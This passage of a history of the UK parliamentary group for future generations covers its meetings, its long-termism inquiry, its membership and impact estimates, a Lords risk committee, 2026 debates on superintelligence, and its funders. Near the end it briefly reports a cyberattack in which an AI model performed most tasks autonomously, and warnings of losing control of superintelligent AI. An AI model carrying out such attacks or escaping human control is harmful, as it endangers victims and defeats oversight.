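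According to Brixey-Williams, naval drones could help a country keep adversaries away from its coast, and would make it harder for American submarines to enter the South China Sea confident of staying hidden. Swarms might put every kind of crewed vessel at risk. He called for the countries with the most advanced technology to hold talks on legal status and codes of conduct. He wanted them to discuss whether states could agree not to trail nuclear submarines autonomously, to reduce nuclear risk. States with nuclear-armed submarines rely on them to survive a first strike because submarines are hard to find. If drones could follow them without a human crew, a government might fear losing its deterrent and feel pressure to use it early in a crisis. A promise not to trail submarines would be hard to verify, since the drones would be as hidden as the submarines. But it would restrict states much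 less than a general ban on autonomous weapons, and every nuclear power with submarines would gain something from it.

Felten had told the group in 2018 that people would use machines to attack one another, and the two speakers at the drone meeting gave examples. In CSER's account, they thought AI could lead to catastrophe through cheap weapons, fragile infrastructure and nuclear rivalry, and neither raised Bostrom's worry about a system that pursues goals its makers never intended.

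### The inquiry and the online events

In March 2020 the Labour MP Bambos Charalambous, by then the group's chair, wrote in *We must look to the long-term*, published by PoliticsHome, that the group had just completed its series on future technologies and risks. It was turning to an inquiry into how policymakers consider the long term. The speakers he announced for the first evidence session, on 10 March, were Lord Kerslake, a former head of the civil service; Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser; and Emma Norris of the Institute for Government.

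The APPG for Future Generations' *Inquiry into Long-Termism Into Policymaking*, a call for written evidence by March 2021, was about how government makes decisions, regardless of the danger. It asked why long-term thinking matters, why it fails, where it has succeeded and how to build more of it into policy. None of its questions named a technology. The secretariat held five sessions by the end of May 2020 and four more over the following 13 months, which matches the total of nine in *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge.

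*APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) lists the inquiry's witnesses, including the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a former ambassador to NATO, the vice-chancellor of Cambridge, the epidemiologist Michael Marmot and the economist Angus Deaton. Some may have sent written evidence rather than spoken. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, names Deaton and another Nobel laureate in economics, Oliver Hart, as speakers at the APPG's events. The APPG has never published the inquiry's report, so readers cannot use it to check whether any of these witnesses discussed AI.

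Between June 2020 and June 2021 the group held 13 events, all online because of the pandemic. They included the four inquiry sessions, the launch of a paper on risk management, some "Recess Reading" events and the launch of *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, including AI. Brian and Hilton do not say who spoke at the "Recess Reading" events or the *Future Proof* launch, or which books or papers the reading events were about.

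### Toby Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh

The group's events list, the surviving write-ups and the secretariat's impact reports do not include Toby Ord or Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh among the speakers, though a reader might expect to find them there. Ord, an Oxford philosopher at FHI, wrote *The Precipice*, and Ó hÉigeartaigh led work on AI at CSER.

Ord's known links to the group are through publications. He is the first author of Ord, Mercer and colleagues' *Future Proof*, and Hilton and Millett are among its other ten authors. He also wrote the foreword to the book in which Hilton described the group's history. The secretariat's *Future Generations Strategy 2020-21* (2020) quotes Ord's line that humanity has the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to ensure that it doesn't. Ord may well have spoken at the launch of *Future Proof*, as lead authors often do, but Angus Mercer, who ran the think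 tank behind the report, could have presented it just as easily. Ord's book *The Precipice*, published in 2020, would have suited a "Recess Reading" event. There is no record of Ord giving the group any estimates of existential risk.

There is some evidence that Ó hÉigeartaigh did not give a talk, at least in the main series. A University of Cambridge case study lists him among the staff whose research contributed to CSER's influence on policy, but not among the four CSER researchers who gave talks at the five events. The university wrote the case study to show how much its researchers had done, so it had good reason to include him if he had spoken. The case study does not cover the inquiry or the online events in the same detail. He is not an author of *Future Proof*.

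### How much of the programme was about AI

One of the eight past events on the group's list was about AI. The group held at least 31 events in all: the inaugural meeting, the launch, five events in 2018 and the 24 that the secretariat counted between March 2019 and June 2021. Only one of these is known to have been mainly about AI, or two if the drone meeting is counted. The share could be a little higher, because the topics of several online events are unknown.

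The secretariat did some work on AI out of public view. In Cargill and John's book, Hilton mentions brief research on AI and autonomous weapons, and support for civil servants working on AI policy. But the APPG for Future Generations lists no AI papers on its research page, where the later entries are about food security, risk management and the reconstruction of Ukraine.

This was partly a choice. The 2020 strategy called existential risk an important issue but "not our sole focus", and treated a general shift towards long-term thinking as a step towards addressing it. It also noted that much of the money came from funders particularly interested in existential risk. A parliament that plans further ahead should handle AI and other issues better, but only if the reforms happen before AI becomes dangerous. In the December 2025 retrospective, posted under the username weeatquince, Hilton concluded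 that more work on specific risks might have achieved more.

Founders Pledge wrote before the 2024 election that, with more money, the group would like to return to AI with events on large language models, cybersecurity in AI systems and lethal autonomous weapons. There is no sign that any of these events took place before the group closed in early 2024. Hilton's account of the group's return in November 2025 mentions the joint event with Ukrainian parliamentarians but no meeting on AI. The account was too early to cover 2026, when such a meeting could have discussed break-ins by AI agents and the argument over model welfare.

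## How parliamentarians responded

Membership and attendance, the simplest evidence of how MPs and peers received the group's work, were at their lowest around the time of the AI meeting. The group had 18 members at its launch in January 2018 and 23 on 5 March 2019, a gain of only five over a period that included the talks on AI, pandemics and nuclear risks. According to the APPG for Future Generations, its events in that period were "poorly attended by Parliamentarians", although plenty of outsiders came. The AI meeting may have drawn more parliamentarians than average because Bostrom was on the panel, but there is no attendance count for that evening.

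Membership grew quickly once the secretariat had paid staff. It reached 75 in April 2020, despite losses at the 2019 election, and 108 in June 2021, about 7.5% of all MPs and peers. The target was 10%. Labour supplied 38 members, the Conservatives 29 and the crossbenches 19. Joining took little effort, since staff invited people who had come to an event or spoken in a relevant debate. Brian and Hilton put median attendance in 2021 at 13 parliamentarians, about an eighth of the membership, and considered only seven MPs highly engaged.

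### The February 2021 launch

In February 2021 the group launched a paper by its secretariat on how Britain manages risk. Brian and Hilton's breakdown of the audience lists nine MPs, 14 peers, two senior civil servants and seven other officials and parliamentary staff, which makes 23 parliamentarians among 32 people. Earlier in the same report, they write that the audience included a BBC journalist and "over 32 cross-party Parliamentarians and senior civil servants", which most readers will take to mean more than 32 parliamentarians, plus civil servants. Founders Pledge overstated the number, telling donors that 32 parliamentarians had come, as well as civil servants.

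The turnout of 23 was still well above the group's median. The event was also the annual general meeting, so some members may have come for that.

The secretariat's feedback survey is even weaker evidence of parliamentary opinion, because it went to contacts outside Parliament. Everyone who replied said the group had helped their work in some way. The percentages for the other questions (27, 36, 55, 64 and 73) match three, four, six, seven and eight people out of eleven. Brian and Hilton report that 64% had become more aware of catastrophic risks, which is probably seven people.

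They also tracked how often speakers in Parliament used the phrase "future generations", which by mid-2021 was 3.6 times as common as in 2013. Some of the increase came from debates on a bill with those words in its title, and the secretariat accepted that the group had caused only part of the increase.

### How the secretariat rated its influence

Brian and Hilton rated policy changes on the size of the benefit if the change went ahead, the group's share of the credit (attribution), and a counterfactual estimate, which was roughly the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. The table compares their 2021 ratings with what Hilton found in December 2025.

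| Change | Impact | Attribution | Counterfactual | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government promise to review how it assesses risks | High | 85% | 67% | Noticeable improvements to risk assessment |
| Scottish National Party promise of a law to protect future generations | Medium | 95% | 95% | Minimal progress towards a commissioner |

The 67% reflects a revised estimate. Before writing the risk paper, the secretariat would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at below 10%. It raised that to about a third because success had come so easily, which suggested that officials might already have been planning a review. Even the revised figure may have been too low. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of civil contingencies, told a Lords committee that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority" for the next risk assessment.

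The 85% figure depends partly on attendance at the February launch, but Cabinet Office staff had promised the review in a private email three months earlier, in November 2020, so the launch cannot have prompted that promise. A letter from the deputy national security adviser is better evidence. It thanked Hilton and said the work had contributed to the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 statement of security and foreign policy, which made the promise public. Hilton and Caroline had written the paper as research affiliates of CSER, so CSER deserves some of the credit.

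The Scottish case shows a larger weakness in the method, which counts a promise as a major policy success even though a promise is not a law. The secretariat was almost certain that it had caused the promise, and may well have been right. Brian and Hilton calculated that the group spent £35,000 for each major policy success, counting the Scottish promise, the review and a new Lords committee. Without the Scottish promise, the figure rises to about £51,000.

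Sam Hilton later concluded that Britain had made "incremental, although not transformative" changes to how it identifies and manages extreme risks, though some of the work may not be public. Hilton still defends the three ratings and recommends that organisations check them again after five and ten years. Other organisations kept pressing for the policies after the group moved on, which helped the policies but makes it harder to tell how much credit each organisation deserves.

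### The Lords committee on risk

The group's best claim to have influenced Parliament is the creation of a House of Lords committee on how Britain prepares for future risks. Rees and 16 other members of the group requested it in spring 2020 as a special inquiry committee, a temporary committee that takes evidence on one subject. The Lords agreed, and set up only two others that year. Hilton, who was finishing the first impact report, had to revise its verdict from "having almost no impact" to "having some impact".

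Hilton argued, perhaps correctly, that nobody else was calling for a general inquiry into risk management, but COVID-19 had just given peers a powerful reason to want one. The idea also appealed to people who disliked the rest of the group's programme. In *Policy-making*, the Conservative peer Lord Bethell (2019) had told the Lords that talk of a commissioner for future generations sent "shivers down my spine". He distrusted anyone who claimed to speak for people without a vote, and argued that British democracy was less short-sighted than its critics believed, since Britain had cut carbon emissions by 40% and committed a fixed share of national income to foreign aid. Yet he supported a permanent Lords committee to study long-term threats.

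Several of the group's past speakers took part in the inquiry. Rees and Des Browne, a research affiliate at CSER, were among the committee's 12 members. Rhodes and Beard gave oral evidence and Avin led a written submission, according to CSER. Lord Harris and Piers Millett, who had spoken to the group in 2018 about power cuts and biotechnology, were also witnesses. Their involvement is the clearest connection between the group's meetings and a body with formal powers, although a committee on extreme risks would probably have found these experts anyway.

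On 13 January 2021 the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee questioned four people about technology: Beard; Stephen Cave, who directed a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence; Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce; and John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*. In its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the committee noted that all four had stressed the value of international efforts on the risks from AI. In its own recommendations on international work, it singled out disease surveillance. The report has separate boxes on climate change, solar storms, biological attack and COVID-19, but none on AI.

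The committee's criticism of how the government assesses risks matters more for AI than these few words about the technology. Officials score each danger for its impact and for its likelihood over the next two years, on scales where each extra point means a tenfold increase. A disaster that experts expect in 15 years gets a low likelihood score however terrible it would be, and once the score rises there may be little time left to prepare. Witnesses warned that a two-year window was particularly unsuitable for fast-changing technologies, and the committee agreed that it would leave assessments of them out of date. The committee also proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a government chief risk officer, to audit the country's plans.

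In the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report, but this committed them to little. Peers did not debate the report until January 2023, 13 months after its publication (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

### Officers' speeches and bills

The members' most visible campaign was for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, led by Lord Bird, the group's co-chair and founder of *The Big Issue*. The bill would create a commissioner for future generations and make ministers assess the long-term effects of their policies. In January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties met young supporters of the bill in short drop-in sessions. That was several times the usual attendance at the group's own events. Only three peers spoke against the bill in the Lords debate. The government had said in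 March 2020 that it could not support an earlier draft, and the secretariat warned readers that bills of this kind rarely become law.

Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP and vice-chair of the group, promoted the bill in the Commons in May 2021. She spoke of growing dangers, including climate change, nuclear proliferation, pandemics and "risks from future technologies", and wanted every new government to publish a risk assessment looking 25 years ahead. According to Brian and Hilton, the secretariat had drafted some words for the speech. So the speech shows that an officer of the group was willing to make its case publicly, but it is poor evidence that the case had spread.

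The speech did not mention AI, nor did any other debate or campaign for which the secretariat claimed credit. Officers may have raised AI on other occasions. If Rees did, that would be little evidence of the group's influence, because he had co-founded CSER years earlier.

### Superintelligence in the Lords in 2026

In January 2026 the Lords held two debates on superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human minds, which Bostrom had asked the group to take seriously. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January and called the arrival of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity (Hansard, 2026). On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on developing it. Both peers had help from ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI.

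Hansard (2026) gives the second debate in full. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, five supported a moratorium or a ban and five thought one unworkable or unwise. Hunt pointed out that rival powers had agreed to limit nuclear weapons in the 1980s and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s. He also cited the philosopher Mary Warnock, who proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Warnock's rule is a good precedent for setting a limit before the technology arrives, but a weaker one for enforcing that limit in other countries.

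Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium was desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. She wanted companies to report how they used AI and to undergo audits. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, called a moratorium unenforceable and asked the government to consider legally requiring developers to open their models to safety testing, which was then voluntary.

Lord Markham, another Conservative, argued most bluntly against it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and large plants that other countries can observe, yet North Korea still built them. Markham argued that superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided halt could let a rogue state build it first. But Hunt had asked for an international halt, and Avin had told the group in 2018 that computing power was concentrated enough to regulate. Markham's argument is stronger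 against a treaty that other states sign and then break.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, defended its policy of having existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use. She said that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had examined more than 30 models. She declined to speculate about legislation and did not mention a moratorium. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones had already attacked the policy of regulating AI at the point of use. He argued that this would be too late for a system that surpasses human intelligence in every field, because people would already have lost control of it.

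In the same speech, Clement-Jones (2026, *Superintelligent AI*) said that more than 100 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's campaign. The campaign calls for a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before deployment and licences for advanced AI. According to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*, its supporters include former defence and AI ministers, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs it. The APPG had attracted a similar number of parliamentarians by 2021, but membership did not commit them to any particular policy, whereas ControlAI's supporters endorsed a demand that the government had refused to meet.

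None of the sources credits the group with any of this. Neither Rees nor Bird spoke in the debate on 29 January, and nobody mentioned the group or the speakers at its 2018 panel. The closest thing to a link is Clement-Jones, who co-chairs the panel's joint host, the APPG on Artificial Intelligence, and sat with Rees on the Lords risk committee. But he attributed his alarm to the researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, among others.

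The change since 2018 has simpler explanations. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were warning about their own products, and peers could cite real incidents. Baroness Foster, for instance, described a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in which one of Anthropic's models carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks on its own.

### Who paid for the secretariat

The APPG for Future Generations named four funders in 2020: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many of its donors give priority to existential risk. Donors with a cause of their own were paying the people who chose the group's speakers and wrote its briefings. This is open to objection because an all-party group appears to express what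 MPs and peers care about.

The secretariat replied in both impact reports that it was "not a lobby group". It said it gave non-partisan support to any parliamentarian who cared about the future, and affected the world only through them. Its claim to be non-partisan is well supported, since the officers came from several parties and the risk paper had forewords by a Conservative and a Labour MP. Bird was also planning a bill before the paid staff arrived, so he did not get the cause from them.

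The denial of lobbying is much less convincing. The secretariat estimated that it spent 35% of its time in 2020–21 on campaigns and 15% on running events. Staff wrote newspaper articles for members to sign and helped redraft Bird's bill to appeal to Conservatives. They also aimed to have five members "willing to submit PQs for us" (formal questions to ministers), although they rarely used this route. Most people would call that lobbying, even if no company stood to profit from it. In its favour, the secretariat published its funders, salaries and working hours, which allows outsiders to make this criticism.

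There is little sign that donors' money drew more attention to AI, which was never one of the paid staff's main subjects. Sam Hilton has since acknowledged that for a time donors may have been funding work that did not closely match their interests, and he regrets not warning them more clearly.
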